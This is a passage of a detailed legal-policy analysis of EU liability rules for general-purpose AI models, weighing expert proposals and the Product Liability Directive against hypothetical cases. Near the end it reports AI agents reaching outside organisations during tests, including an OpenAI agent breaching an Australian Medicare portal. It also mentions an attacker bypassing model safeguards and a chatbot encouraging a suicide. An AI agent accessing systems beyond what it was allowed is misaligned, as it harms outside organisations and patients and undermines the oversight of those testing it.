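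Another reply to the objection is that the presumption would have required a breach. A provider that had carried out the required evaluations and precautions would not have faced it, even if a customer then did something nobody had imagined. A provider that had skipped them could not fairly complain that the harm was unforeseeable, since testing is partly meant to find out what might go wrong. Hacker had made a related point about national law, under which some courts excuse a defendant if the damage was objectively unforeseeable when it acted. He argued that people can foresee in general that an AI system will do unforeseeable things, and that EU law should make clear that victims can recover for the harm these cause.

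The objection about vagueness was stronger in 2024 than it is now. The first draft of the code of practice appeared on 14 November 2024, two months after the study. The final version appeared in July 2025, when the Commission was already completing its withdrawal of the directive. A provider deciding in autumn 2024 whether to support Hacker's presumption would not have known what compliance involved.

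### A regulation for all software

Hacker's most ambitious recommendation was to adopt a software liability regulation instead of special liability rules for AI. The Product Liability Directive already treats AI and other software alike, and a person harmed by a complicated conventional program can find it just as hard to prove why it failed. The line between AI and other software is also unclear. His 2022 paper noted that the draft AI Act's definition could include linear regression, a simple statistical method that industries have used for decades, but exclude a conventional program with thousands of variables that might be much harder to explain.

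This change would have removed model providers' argument that a model is not an "AI system". A general-purpose model is presumably software, so a claimant would not have needed the officials' interpretation to bring its developer within the law.

Under the study's plan, courts could have ordered disclosure about any software. For software without AI, they would have presumed causation only where the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove, as the Commission had proposed for AI systems that are not high-risk. MediaLaws finds two problems with this. Courts were supposed to judge difficulty by features such as autonomy and opacity, which conventional software may not have. Developers of conventional software also have no list of AI Act duties to follow, so they would find it harder to know how to avoid liability.

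Denmark objected to the whole idea and, in its comments to the Council, cited Parliament's study as a reason not to go beyond the rebuttable presumption already proposed. A law covering all software would no longer be a limited aid to proof in particular AI cases. It would also further weaken the AI Act's grading by risk. Denmark already feared that providers of lower-risk AI would feel pressure to adopt high-risk safeguards, and such a law would extend that pressure to ordinary software.

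Hacker's answer, in effect, is that the AI Act's risk grades are the wrong measure for liability because they don't account for the five people in the million. His plan also kept some grading, since ordinary software would have faced the weaker presumption. Denmark's argument overstates the effect of that presumption, which concerned causation, so a claimant would still have had to prove a breach. The supplier of a restaurant booking app does not breach a duty by omitting safeguards that the law requires only from the maker of a surgical robot. Denmark's objection is more convincing about disclosure. Anyone who had suffered damage in some way connected with a small supplier's program could have demanded its records, and the supplier would have had to pay a lawyer to deal with the demand even if it had done nothing wrong.

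Hacker wanted a regulation so that the same rules would apply in every member state, because national versions of a directive can differ and companies would benefit from one standard. He accepted, according to LexBlog, that this might break with some countries' legal traditions. But uniform rules can take rights away from claimants. Croatia told the Council that under its general law a person who causes damage must pay unless they prove that it was not their fault. A fully uniform regulation that required claimants to prove a breach would have left Croatian victims worse off. The Netherlands insisted for similar reasons that EU rules should set only a minimum, and Czechia feared that special rules on AI could overshadow national ones more favourable to victims.

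A regulation was also politically unlikely. Linklaters considered this proposal and the ones on strict liability the most controversial, because they interfered so deeply with national law. The Council adopted the new Product Liability Directive as a directive on 10 October 2024, which made it even harder to argue that its companion should be a regulation. Hungary's draft later that month dropped risk categories, whereas the study had proposed adding to them.

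### Banned systems and strict liability

The study proposed its strictest liability rules for AI systems that the AI Act bans. A company that breaks the ban can be fined, but the proposed directive contained no specific provision for the people it harms. Linklaters reports that Hacker recommended strict liability, while MediaLaws describes this as one of two options. The other was an irrebuttable presumption of both the company's fault and its influence on the output. The two options would probably differ little for victims, who would have to prove only that the system had harmed them. Latvia supported strict liability for banned systems, and Belgium asked how a directive meant to help victims could leave out people harmed by the most dangerous systems.

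A model provider would seldom have been the main target of this rule. If a company used the US model to build a banned product, such as a chatbot that manipulates children into hurting themselves, that company would be strictly liable. The US provider could argue that it had sold a lawful model for general use and had not developed the banned system.

For other AI, Hacker was more cautious than some reports suggest. Parliament's summary of his study says that it "discusses" a mixture of fault-based and strict liability. According to Noerr, the study says lawmakers should consider strict liability for certain systems. Strict liability would simplify compensation and make companies pay for the harm they cause. It could also discourage small developers, invite vexatious lawsuits and keep useful products off the market. MediaLaws criticises the study for listing these considerations without showing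 how to balance them.

Hacker had been more definite in a 2022 paper, which distinguished between AI that should never harm anyone if it works properly, such as a self-driving car, and AI that must disappoint some people to work, such as a credit-scoring tool. For high-risk systems of the first kind, he proposed full strict liability, under which the claimant would have to prove only causation. For the second kind, he proposed a presumption of fault that the company could rebut, because under strict liability a bank would owe compensation to everyone it had correctly refused a loan.

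He did not want strict liability for general-purpose models as such. He argued that if a model was used in 1,000 applications and only one was high-risk, its developer could not control or insure against liability that treated all 1,000 as dangerous. He proposed making the developer strictly liable only when the product built on the model was high-risk. The victim could then claim the full amount from either the developer or the company that used the model, and the two would divide the cost under an agreement made in advance. For other products, courts would presume fault and causation, and the developer could rebut both presumptions.

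The 2024 study's proposal was mostly the milder of the two schemes for the US company in the three test cases. It looks stricter because it would extend the directive to general-purpose AI regardless of how customers use it.

| | Hacker's 2022 paper | Hacker's 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: repair assistant | Fault and causation presumed, open to rebuttal | Disclosure, if the category covers the model; causation presumed once the claimant proves an Article 55 breach |
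| Case B: boiler agent | Strict liability, jointly with the heating company | Disclosure; causation presumed once the claimant proves an Article 55 breach |
| Case C: attack using the model | Probably fault and causation presumed, open to rebuttal | Disclosure; causation presumed once the claimant proves an Article 55 breach |

Under the 2022 scheme, the family in case B would not have had to prove that the US company did something wrong, which is the hardest part of their claim. The customer in case A would also have been better off. The 2022 paper recommended removing the recital that excluded damage caused by people acting on an AI system's advice, and Belgium quoted the paper's warning that companies could escape the directive by having an employee "rubberstamp" whatever the AI suggested.

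The study's scheme fits case C best. Article 55 is meant to prevent harms such as an attack that kills people in several countries, so the provider's evaluations and records would be directly relevant. The victims' relatives could have obtained them without showing that any product was high-risk. But the relatives would still have had to prove that the model's output contributed to the deaths, and the attacker might have found the same information elsewhere.

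Hacker treated strict liability cautiously, but a later Parliament study called for a dedicated strict liability law for high-risk AI, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*. Parliament published that study on 24 July 2025, eight days after the Commission approved the directive's withdrawal.

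## The case for liability without fault for general-purpose developers

The proposals in Hacker's study would have made a model provider's carelessness easier to prove. Other lawyers would remove the need to prove carelessness at all, because a careful provider can still sell a model that injures people, and because courts have no good way to decide how careful the provider should have been. *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (Fernandez, 2023), written for the Future of Life Institute, proposed strict liability for general-purpose AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study requested by Parliament's legal affairs committee, proposed it for high-risk AI. The US company in the three test cases would be a main defendant under Fernandez's proposal but rarely one under Bertolini's.

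### Why carelessness may be the wrong test

Even if the US company in case A tests its model thoroughly and does everything else a reasonable developer would do, the model will sometimes describe a live wire as safe. Under fault-based rules the company then owes the customer nothing, although it earns money from the model and the customer had no say in how the company built it. Fernandez calls such risks "non-reciprocal", because the public does not expose an AI company to any comparable danger. By contrast, two neighbours who both keep large dogs endanger each other about equally, so it may be fair for each to pay only if careless.

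Economists add that a fault rule affects how carefully a company does something but not how much of it the company does. Suppose a provider takes every reasonable precaution with a medical advice feature that earns €3 million a year but still causes €5 million in injuries a year. Under a fault rule, the provider pays nothing and keeps selling. Under strict liability, it would lose €2 million a year. That would give it a reason to restrict or withdraw the feature, if developers respond to such costs as economists assume.

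A fault rule also requires a judge to know what a careful provider would have done. Fernandez argued in 2023 that there were no accepted standards for this. Technical experts help judges decide difficult patent cases, but even experts may be unable to explain why a large model gave a particular answer. This difficulty seems a stronger argument for liability without fault than claimants' lack of documents, which disclosure rules could partly remedy. The argument is somewhat weaker now that a court can compare a systemic-risk provider's conduct with the AI Act's code of practice, though the code would be of little help to a judge in a case about wiring advice.

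### The Future of Life Institute's proposal

The institute published its proposal on 28 November 2023, while Parliament and the governments were still negotiating the AI Act. It covers any AI system that can do a range of distinct tasks, including some its developer did not specifically train it to do. This includes finished products, such as chatbots, and the models other companies build on. The threshold is 10^23 calculations during training, low enough to include Meta's Llama 2 and many other models in use in 2023. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 presumes systemic risk only above 10^25, a hundred times as many, so the proposal would reach well beyond the most capable models.

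Liability without fault would apply to general-purpose AI whether or not it was high-risk. Fernandez points out that people can use general-purpose AI to write code or create weapons, neither of which is on the AI Act's list of sensitive uses. High-risk systems built for one purpose would face a milder rule, under which the provider could escape liability by proving that it had taken proper care or that its system had not caused the damage. A tool trained only to sort CVs would therefore be treated more leniently than a general chatbot. The reason given is that single-purpose tools are more predictable and already have to meet the AI Act's strictest requirements. *FLI AI Liability Directive* (Fernandez, 2023), a summary of the same date, extends the milder rule to some single-purpose systems outside the high-risk list.

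The proposal is also meant to protect integrators. Most European companies in this market build on other companies' models, and Fernandez counted only two European developers of general-purpose AI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The paper compares the terms of service of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five offered their services "as is", and four limited their liability to $200 or less, or to the price paid. So a small integrator could owe a victim hundreds of thousands of euros and recover almost nothing from the company whose model failed.

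Fernandez would therefore make the model provider and the companies further down the chain jointly liable. The victim could recover the full amount from any of them, and neither contracts nor financial ceilings could limit what the model provider owed. The companies would then divide the cost based partly on what each had known about the danger. A developer's model card, which describes a model's abilities and known risks, would be evidence of what the developer knew. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, for example, warned that the model could give advice on planning attacks. One drawback is that a developer that described its model's weaknesses honestly might pay more than one that wrote a vague card. The AI Act's documentation duties now limit how vague a provider can be, at least towards regulators and integrators.

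Fernandez would include open-source models, whether or not anyone makes money from them. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model. Fernandez would allow at most a narrow exemption for purely academic research, provided the researchers keep the model secure, do not share it and submit it to outside audits.

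The proposal also covers non-material harm, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. France, Belgium and Spain treat such harm much like any other, while Germany, Italy and Poland compensate it only where a law specifically says so. The victim of a discriminatory credit-scoring system might therefore win compensation in France but not in Germany.

Fernandez goes further and asks for compensation for "systemic" harm to society. The example given is a faked recording, released two days before an election in Slovakia, in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. This is the least developed part of the proposal. No individual suffered a material loss, so it is hard to see who should be compensated or how a court would calculate the amount.

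### Bertolini's study for the Parliament

Bertolini, a professor of private law, is more interested in whether victims are compensated than in what makes general-purpose models special. He doubts that liability rules do much to make products safer and would design them mainly for compensation.

Bertolini finds both of the Commission's 2022 proposals insufficient by that measure. Liability under the revised Product Liability Directive still depends on whether a product was unsafe, so the directive may not help when an AI system merely performs badly. A manufacturer can also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. Bertolini expects claimants to use the directive as rarely as its predecessor, under which courts in 25 member states heard only 798 cases between 2000 and 2016. One reason for the low number is that the law does not cover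 the defective product itself. In a 2016 Italian case, the owner of a burnt-out camper van that had cost over €70,000 could claim only for the belongings inside it.

He thought that adopting the AI Liability Directive unchanged would be even worse than withdrawing it, because claimants would have done a lot of work for a small procedural advantage, national courts would have preferred their own rules, and the directive would have made a better law less likely. He ranked strict liability for high-risk systems first among his four options, ideally in a regulation. His second choice was a special fault rule for the same systems, with the burden of proof on the company.

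Bertolini describes expert opinion as unanimous in favour of a separate strict liability rule, but his own table shows four of six expert reports in favour and two that did not address the point. One of the four is his own earlier study, and another is by Hacker, who was more hesitant than the table suggests.

He thinks the victim should always know whom to sue. He illustrates the problem with a driver who has an AI-controlled prosthetic arm and dies after leaving the road. The driver may have made a mistake, the arm may have misread a nerve signal, or somebody may have serviced it badly. Joint liability works when several companies all contributed to an accident and only their shares are in doubt, but here it is unclear which of them contributed at all. If a law made every company pay regardless, each would insure against the whole risk, and customers would pay several premiums for the same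 accident.

This is a serious objection to the institute's design, which makes everyone in the chain jointly liable. Bertolini would instead make one company pay all the compensation. That company would be "the last party entering into contact with the victim" that controlled the AI and used it to provide a product or service, and it could then recover money from its suppliers.

### Whether the model provider could be the single party

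Parliament's 2020 resolution would have reached model providers more easily. It would have made "back-end operators" strictly liable for high-risk systems, alongside the companies that used those systems. Back-end operators were companies that continuously defined the technology's features, provided data and essential support, and so had some control over the risk. A company that runs a model on its own servers and regularly updates it fits this description well. Bertolini criticises the resolution for allowing several operators in one case, and his solution would remove this route to holding model providers liable.

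He says lawmakers could name the responsible party by defining a single operator or, as he prefers, by using the AI Act's terms "provider" and "deployer". The definition of "provider" he quotes expressly includes a company that develops "a general-purpose AI model" and places it on the market. On its own, that definition would include the US company.

But the rule would apply only to damage from high-risk AI systems, and a court would choose between provider and deployer based on how the victim encountered the system. The company whose name was on the product would pay if the victim was using it, while a business that was using the system in its work would pay for the harm that resulted. In case B the liable company would probably be the heating company, which supplied the boiler agent under its own name. The US company would have to pay the family directly only if it had sold the agent itself.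 Otherwise it would face a recourse claim from the heating company.

In the study, Bertolini argues against special rules for AI that is not high-risk, because the term "AI system" is so broad that this category could include anything from a smart toothbrush to a large language model. This suggests he would leave an ordinary chatbot to product liability and national law.

He does mention joint liability of provider and deployer as a possible extra protection. If lawmakers added it and kept the AI Act's definition of "provider", a claimant could argue that the definition covers the model's developer. A court might well reject this argument, because accepting it would bring back the uncertainty that making a single party liable was supposed to remove.

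### Who pays, for what and with which defences

| | Fernandez | Bertolini |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | General-purpose systems above the computing threshold, whatever their use | High-risk systems |
| Who pays the victim | Everyone in the chain, jointly | The company that supplied the product or used the system |
| Model provider's position | Direct defendant | Usually only a target for recourse |
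| Harm covered | Material, non-material and systemic | Any type that national law compensates, plus damage to the AI system itself |
| Defences | None specified | Force majeure, and possibly a reckless victim |
| Cap on compensation | Prohibited | None |
| Insurance | No duty specified for general-purpose systems | Companies expected to insure themselves |

Force majeure means an overwhelming outside event, such as an earthquake. A company could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful or that the AI had acted on its own.

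Both designs reject caps, which Parliament had supported in 2020. Its resolution limited compensation for deaths and injuries to €2 million for each operation of an AI system, however many people were hurt. If a driverless train crashed and killed 100 passengers, their families would have shared that sum, or €20,000 for each death. Bertolini objects that no single figure can suit both a smart-home device and a driverless car.

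Without a cap on liability, insurers find it harder to price the risk, and Bertolini's plan relies on insurance. The problem would be worse for general-purpose models, because one flaw can cause accidents in thousands of products at once.

### Objections and replies

Small companies have reason to worry about both designs. Under Bertolini's, a small integrator pays first and must then try to recover the money from a much larger supplier. Bertolini answers that the integrator can insure itself, raise its prices and combine many similar claims into one lawsuit against the supplier. However, the supplier's contract may rule out that lawsuit. He also argues that liability cannot add to a company's costs, because the company pays only for damage it causes. That may be true for society as a whole, but a company that now leaves its customers to bear their losses would pay more.

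The institute's design is better for integrators, since a victim could sue the US company directly. Integrators might still have to pay, because a victim might find it easier to demand the full amount from a local retailer. The design would be harsh on small model developers, because a start-up whose model was just above the threshold would have the same unlimited liability as Google.

Hacker objected in 2022 that a developer cannot control or insure against everything its customers do with a model. Fernandez replies that the provider chooses the safeguards, decides when to release the model and knows more than anyone else about its training and testing. Bertolini's reasoning gives the objection more weight, because he bases strict liability on control as well as profit. The US company profits from the boiler agent, but the heating company decided to connect it to a boiler. A provider that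 runs its own model still has some control in this case, because it can forbid dangerous uses, charge more for them or cut off a customer.

The developer of an open model can do none of this after release. The institute treats that as a reason for liability, while a supporter of open models would expect liability to stop people from publishing them. Both could be right. A developer that gives its model away also cannot spread the cost of insurance among its users by raising the price. Fernandez replies that a broad exemption would reward large companies for calling their products "open source", and gives Llama 2 as an example of a commercial model with that label. This is a good argument against exempting Meta, but a weaker one against exempting a university group or a volunteer project.

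Bertolini's design would put less of a burden on developers of open models, because the integrator that chose the free model would pay the victim. The integrator might then be unable to recover anything from the developer, since the Product Liability Directive exempts open-source software that the developer supplies outside a commercial activity.

Another objection is that the EU already has strict product liability, so a second regime would only create confusion. But both designs would let some victims claim without proving a defect. Bertolini expects claimants to prefer the new rule, leaving product liability mainly for disputes between companies. Using it that way is less straightforward than he suggests, because companies cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive. The heating company would probably have to take over the family's claim first.

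### Cases A and C under each design

In case A, the institute's rule would apply because the repair assistant runs on a model above the threshold. The customer would have to show that the assistant called the wire safe and that this led to the shock. The customer could then demand full compensation from either the retailer or the US company, without finding out whether the model or the retailer's product data had caused the wrong answer. The two companies would have to settle that between themselves. They might argue that the customer should have switched off the power first. The proposal does not specify any defences, so national law would probably decide how much that mattered.

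Under Bertolini's design, the same customer would gain nothing, because a repair assistant is not high-risk. Even if lawmakers added such assistants to the high-risk list, the retailer would pay, since its name is on the product.

The victims' relatives in case C would also do better under the institute's proposal. They would not have to prove that the US company's safeguards were inadequate, only that its model had helped to cause the deaths. The company would argue that the attacker caused the deaths. The relatives' best answer is that deliberate misuse is one of the dangers that make general-purpose models risky, and that the company may have warned of it in its own model card. But the proposal does not specify whether an attacker's crime would break the chain of causation. It also does not require the company to carry insurance, so the damages after a large attack could exceed what the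 company can pay.

Bertolini's strict liability rule would probably not apply to case C, because a general chatbot is not normally high-risk. If it were, the US company would be the obvious defendant, as there is no integrator. But his test for finding the responsible company assumes that the victim was using a product or that a business was using the system in its work, and neither is true when an attacker kills people. The company might also plead force majeure, though this would not be very convincing if it had known that people might misuse the model in this way.

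Bertolini's second choice, the special fault rule, contains a provision that fits the case better. If an outsider interferes with a system and cannot be found or cannot pay, the company responsible for the system must pay. Bypassing a model's safeguards might count as interference. But he treats this provision as optional, and it too would apply only to high-risk systems.

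## The view that existing product liability law is enough

Several governments and many members of Parliament concluded that, with the Product Liability Directive, the EU already had the rules it needed. In their view, makers of defective software would be liable without proof of fault, national courts would handle negligence claims, and a further law could wait until someone found a gap. Fernandez and Bertolini both found the directive too weak and proposed new rules alongside it.

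### The case against a new law

France made this argument most fully. In its October 2024 comments to the Council of the European Union, it pointed out that injured people will not always need to prove fault, because AI systems now come under the Product Liability Directive. It wanted lawmakers to act only on clearly identified technical and legal difficulties, and it saw none here. France responded to the worry that victims would not know whom to sue by saying that the AI Act makes companies enter high-risk systems in a public database with contact details. The database would help a rejected job applicant find the maker of a CV-sorting tool, but it would not help the customer in case A, whose repair assistant is not high-risk.

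Czechia thought it hard to judge whether new rules were necessary when nobody had experience of AI liability cases. Czech law already imposes liability without fault for damage caused by vehicles, objects and the running of a business. In each situation, the victim can easily tell whom to sue, and the person sued can then seek compensation from whoever was really responsible. Denmark wanted to limit the proposed directive to high-risk systems, partly because it was concerned about overlap with the Product Liability Directive.

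The most prominent sceptic in Parliament was Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative and rapporteur for the internal market committee's opinion. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* describes the committee's debate on 28 January 2025, two weeks before the Commission announced the withdrawal. Złotowski rejected the text, said that new legislation would harm business, and wanted to see the full impact of the Product Liability Directive first. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, said that many of the people she had consulted knew of no case that existing law would fail to cover. Axel Voss, who led the file as a whole, answered that the EU had 27 different liability laws and might do well to combine them, but he was willing to drop the proposal if it added nothing.

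Złotowski's argument was about timing, whereas Hahn's was about coverage, and anyone can check hers against the text.

### The model as a product and as a component

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, whether the software is stored on a device, runs in the cloud or is supplied by subscription. The recitals mention AI systems and their providers but not general-purpose models. The proposed AI Liability Directive had the same gap, but it matters less in the Product Liability Directive because a model is software whether or not it is also an "AI system".

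The European Commission took this view in its July 2024 analysis. It wrote that the maker of a general-purpose model is liable "like any other manufacturer", even if another company has built the model into its own product. The analysis does not bind the courts, and a provider could still argue that model weights are only a file full of numbers, covered by a recital that excludes the content of digital files and "the mere source code of software". That argument seems weak where the provider runs the model for its customers, since the same recital refers to the damage software can cause "through its execution".

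The directive also does not depend on the AI Act's risk categories, so the same rules apply to the family with the boiler and the customer with the light fitting.

A model inside another company's product is a component. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the victim can claim the full amount from either the component's maker or the product's maker. The component's maker is liable only if the product's maker connected the component or agreed to its connection, as the heating company did in case B. The component's maker is not liable if it proves that the defect is due to the product's design or to instructions from the product's maker. Bertuzzi (2024), in *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, expects model providers to argue that the integrator caused the defect by the way it used the model. The US company would have a good argument of this kind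 if the heating company had fitted no independent pressure cut-off. The defence based on instructions would help it less, because "instructions" seems to mean an order placed with a supplier, and the heating company gave its instructions to the model.

### Control after the sale

Under the 1985 law, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product into circulation. The new directive keeps this defence but withdraws it where the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of a safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates. A provider that runs a model on its own servers and revises it every few weeks therefore keeps control of it. If an update in June makes the model prone to errors about pressure limits, the US company cannot defend itself by arguing that the model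 was safe in March.

Integrators often adapt a model by training it further on their own data. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. Bertuzzi notes that this rule normally applies to finished products but that courts might extend it to components. Even then, to rely on the rule, the model provider would have to show that the change was outside its control, and control includes changes that it authorises or consents to. A provider that sells further training as a service could hardly deny that it had consented. The developer of a model that anyone can download and alter would find it easier to deny consent.

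Scévole de Cazotte of the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform told Bertuzzi that this idea of control does not fit the nature of software, whose features depend on how people use it. He has a point about downloaded software, which a customer may run for years without accepting an update. His objection is less convincing for a hosted model, because the provider can change it or cut off a customer at any time.

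### What makes a model defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court asks what the public at large may expect. It considers how the company presents the product, its foreseeable uses, other products likely to be connected to it, and any ability the product has to keep learning after the sale.

Some of the details favour people injured by AI. A warning does not make an unsafe product safe, so a line under the chat window telling users to check important answers would not decide case A. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. Once someone proves that one product is defective, a court may treat others from the same production series as defective without examining them. Every customer of a hosted model uses the same model, so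 the first successful claim could make the second much easier, at least until the provider updates the model.

It is harder to know what safety the public may expect from a model with no particular purpose. Andrew Tettenborn, a law professor in Swansea, told Bertuzzi that it is "difficult enough to prove defectiveness for a normal product". In case B, a defect is easier to prove in the heating company's agent, since people can expect a boiler control to respect the pressure limit. Whether they can expect this of the model depends largely on how the US company sells it. If the US company advertises agents that operate machinery, a court will probably decide that they can. If its terms forbid such uses, the US company will blame the heating company, and the family will reply that customers predictably ignore terms. Bertuzzi adds that the AI Act sets much stricter duties for applications than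 for models, which also makes a defect easier to prove in the application. The directive's rules on evidence and its presumptions may narrow the difference.

The development risk defence, which Bertolini criticised, exempts manufacturers from liability for undiscoverable defects. It could help with behaviour that no researcher had seen before, but not much with well-known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to invent facts. If a product is still within the manufacturer's control after launch, knowledge that emerges later also counts in deciding whether the defect was discoverable, so the provider of a hosted model has to keep up with the research.

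Case C is the hardest test of what counts as a defect. The relatives would argue that the public can expect a powerful model to have safeguards that an attacker cannot easily get round. The directive gives them some support, because a manufacturer's liability does not shrink when a third party also contributes to the damage, for instance by exploiting a security flaw. But that rule only applies once the relatives have shown that the model was defective. Under the recitals, foreseeable use includes use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and a mass killing is not lawful. A court could therefore decide that helping a murderer does not make a model defective, just as being used in a murder does not make a kitchen knife defective. Much would depend on how easily the attacker got past the safeguards.

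### Providers outside the EU

An injured person can sue the US company directly, but may have trouble collecting damages. The directive therefore also allows claims against the importer of the product or component and the manufacturer's authorised representative, a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to carry out certain legal tasks for the manufacturer. The AI Act requires model providers from outside the EU to appoint such a representative. If there is neither an importer nor a representative, a company that handles storage and dispatch can be liable, though this will rarely matter for software delivered over the internet.

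In cases A and B, these rules are only a fallback, because the victims can sue the retailer or the heating company. They matter more in case C, where there is no integrator. US technology companies often sell in Europe through a subsidiary, which might count as the importer. A representative may be a much smaller firm, so the relatives could have a valid claim against it that it could not pay.

Distributors are liable only if they fail to identify a responsible company in the EU, or their own supplier, within a month of being asked.

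### Models that developers give away

The directive's exception for non-commercial open-source software covers programs that anyone may run, copy, change and pass on. If a retailer builds its repair assistant on a model that volunteers published, the retailer, but not the volunteers, can be liable for defects in the model.

The directive covers products supplied free of charge in the course of business. It also treats supplying software in exchange for personal data as commercial, unless the developer uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The open-source exception therefore fits a university group better than Meta. A company that gives away a model to attract customers for its paid services would have difficulty relying on the exception, and it might also fail to qualify if its licence bars certain users or uses.

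### Who can claim, and for what

So far, the sceptics' case holds up fairly well. Victims can sue a model provider whatever the risk category of the product that contains its model, and no contract with an integrator can remove their rights against the provider. The case is weaker on what victims can claim for.

Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. They cannot claim for property used exclusively for work or data used even partly for work. Januschewsky notes that the new law drops the old requirement that claimants bear the first €500 of property damage themselves.

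In case B, the family can recover medical costs, lost income and the cost of repairing the house. Compensation for pain depends on national law. The directive excludes damage to the defective product itself and to any product damaged by a defective component that its manufacturer built in. If the heating company sold the boiler with the agent inside, the family probably cannot recover the price of the boiler. They have a better chance if the company added the agent to a boiler they already owned.

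The exclusion of financial loss affects many ordinary uses of AI agents. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan Chase's warning in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses themselves. Under the directive, whoever develops such an agent, or sells it under its own brand, is a manufacturer. A customer can claim under the directive if the agent deletes their family photographs, but not if it empties their savings account.

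Hahn's informants could correctly reply that someone in this position can still sue for breach of contract or negligence, since the directive expressly preserves such claims. But this means that the "existing law" on financial loss, discrimination and harm to companies is national fault law, with the problems of proof that the Commission had wanted to ease.

### Advice that injures people

The customer in case A suffered the kind of injury that the directive covers, but the claim is difficult because the assistant caused the injury by giving bad advice.

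In *Krone* (2021), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a newspaper containing incorrect health advice was not a defective product. A column in the Austrian *Kronen Zeitung* had told readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who did so for about three hours had a toxic skin reaction. The court reasoned that the advice was a service separate from the printed paper, which was itself harmless. The new directive keeps this approach, since its recitals state that information is not a product.

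The retailer and the US company would compare the assistant's answer to the newspaper column. Bertuzzi expects AI companies to use this defence but sees weaknesses in it, because *Krone* concerned a simple finished product, whereas a model can be a component. It may also be a "related service", the directive's term for a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions.

The directive's examples also help the customer. The supply of traffic data to a navigation system and a service that tracks a user's health through a device's sensors both count as components, even though they provide information that people act on. Under the directive, courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, has failed to do so, and an alarm that stays silent during a fire injures people only by failing to inform them.

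The customer seems to have the better argument. The assistant's purpose is to produce answers, so a tendency to call live wires safe is a fault in how the software works, whereas a newspaper is the same object whatever its columnist writes. Still, the recital makes no exception for information generated by software, and a cautious judge could follow it literally. Bertuzzi recalls a Belgian man who took his own life in 2023 after a chatbot had encouraged him to sacrifice himself for the climate. On a literal reading, everything the chatbot wrote would be mere information, and his family would have no product liability claim.

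Case B does not raise this problem, because the agent's output was a command to a machine.

### Harm during testing

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Placing a product on the market means supplying it for the first time in the EU in the course of business. Putting it into service means using it for the first time in the EU, also in the course of business, when it has not yet been placed on the market. The defence hardly matters for most products, because prototypes seldom leave the laboratory, but it may matter more for AI agents. Jahangir reports that the Commission is looking into incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly reached outside organisations during tests.

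In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Suppose an agent did the same to a public health insurer in Belgium. The insurer could not claim under the Product Liability Directive, because it is not a natural person. Patients whose records the agent had only read could not claim either, since the recitals distinguish leaks from the destruction of data. Even if the agent had deleted the records, their loss would probably not be compensated, because the insurer uses them for its work. That leaves patients who were injured, perhaps because a corrupted record led a doctor to prescribe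 the wrong drug, or because the breach caused a medically recognised psychological illness.

Such a patient's claim would then depend on whether the company had released the model. If the agent ran on a model already on sale in the EU, the defence would probably fail, although the company might argue that its internal agent was a different product. If the model was unreleased, the patient would have to argue that the company had put it into service in the EU. The definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use, so a company whose staff in Dublin use an unreleased model to write code may well have put it into service there. The argument seems weaker for a test on servers in California, even if the agent reaches a computer in Belgium. The patient could argue that operating a Belgian portal is use in Belgium, but this stretches wording that lawmakers chose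 with lifts and medical devices in mind.

Companies therefore have the strongest defence at the stage when they know least about what a model will do. Other laws fill part of the gap. The directive does not affect compensation under data protection law, but if a court decides that the AI company was not responsible for handling the data, a patient might have to sue the insurer for poor security. The insurer could bring a claim for carelessness under national law. Risto Uuk told Jahangir that several members of Parliament see a legislative gap here that leaves people and European businesses without full protection when large companies' experiments cause harm.

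### Which countries have adopted the directive

The sceptics relied on a directive that most member states were slow to adopt. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) surveyed all 27 countries less than four months before the 9 December deadline.

| Position in late summer 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
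| First steps, no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since joined the first group. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced a Bundestag vote for 8 October, and *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the following day, confirms that the law passed. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reported on 1 December that the German rules would cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. At least four countries have therefore adopted their laws in time. The Netherlands and Slovakia were also close to adopting theirs in the summer. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, according to Januschewsky, but its parliament has not yet received a bill.

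France is the most awkward case. In 2024 it told the other governments that victims could rely on the new directive, but by late summer 2026 it had still not published a draft, though it had set up a working group and consulted interested parties.

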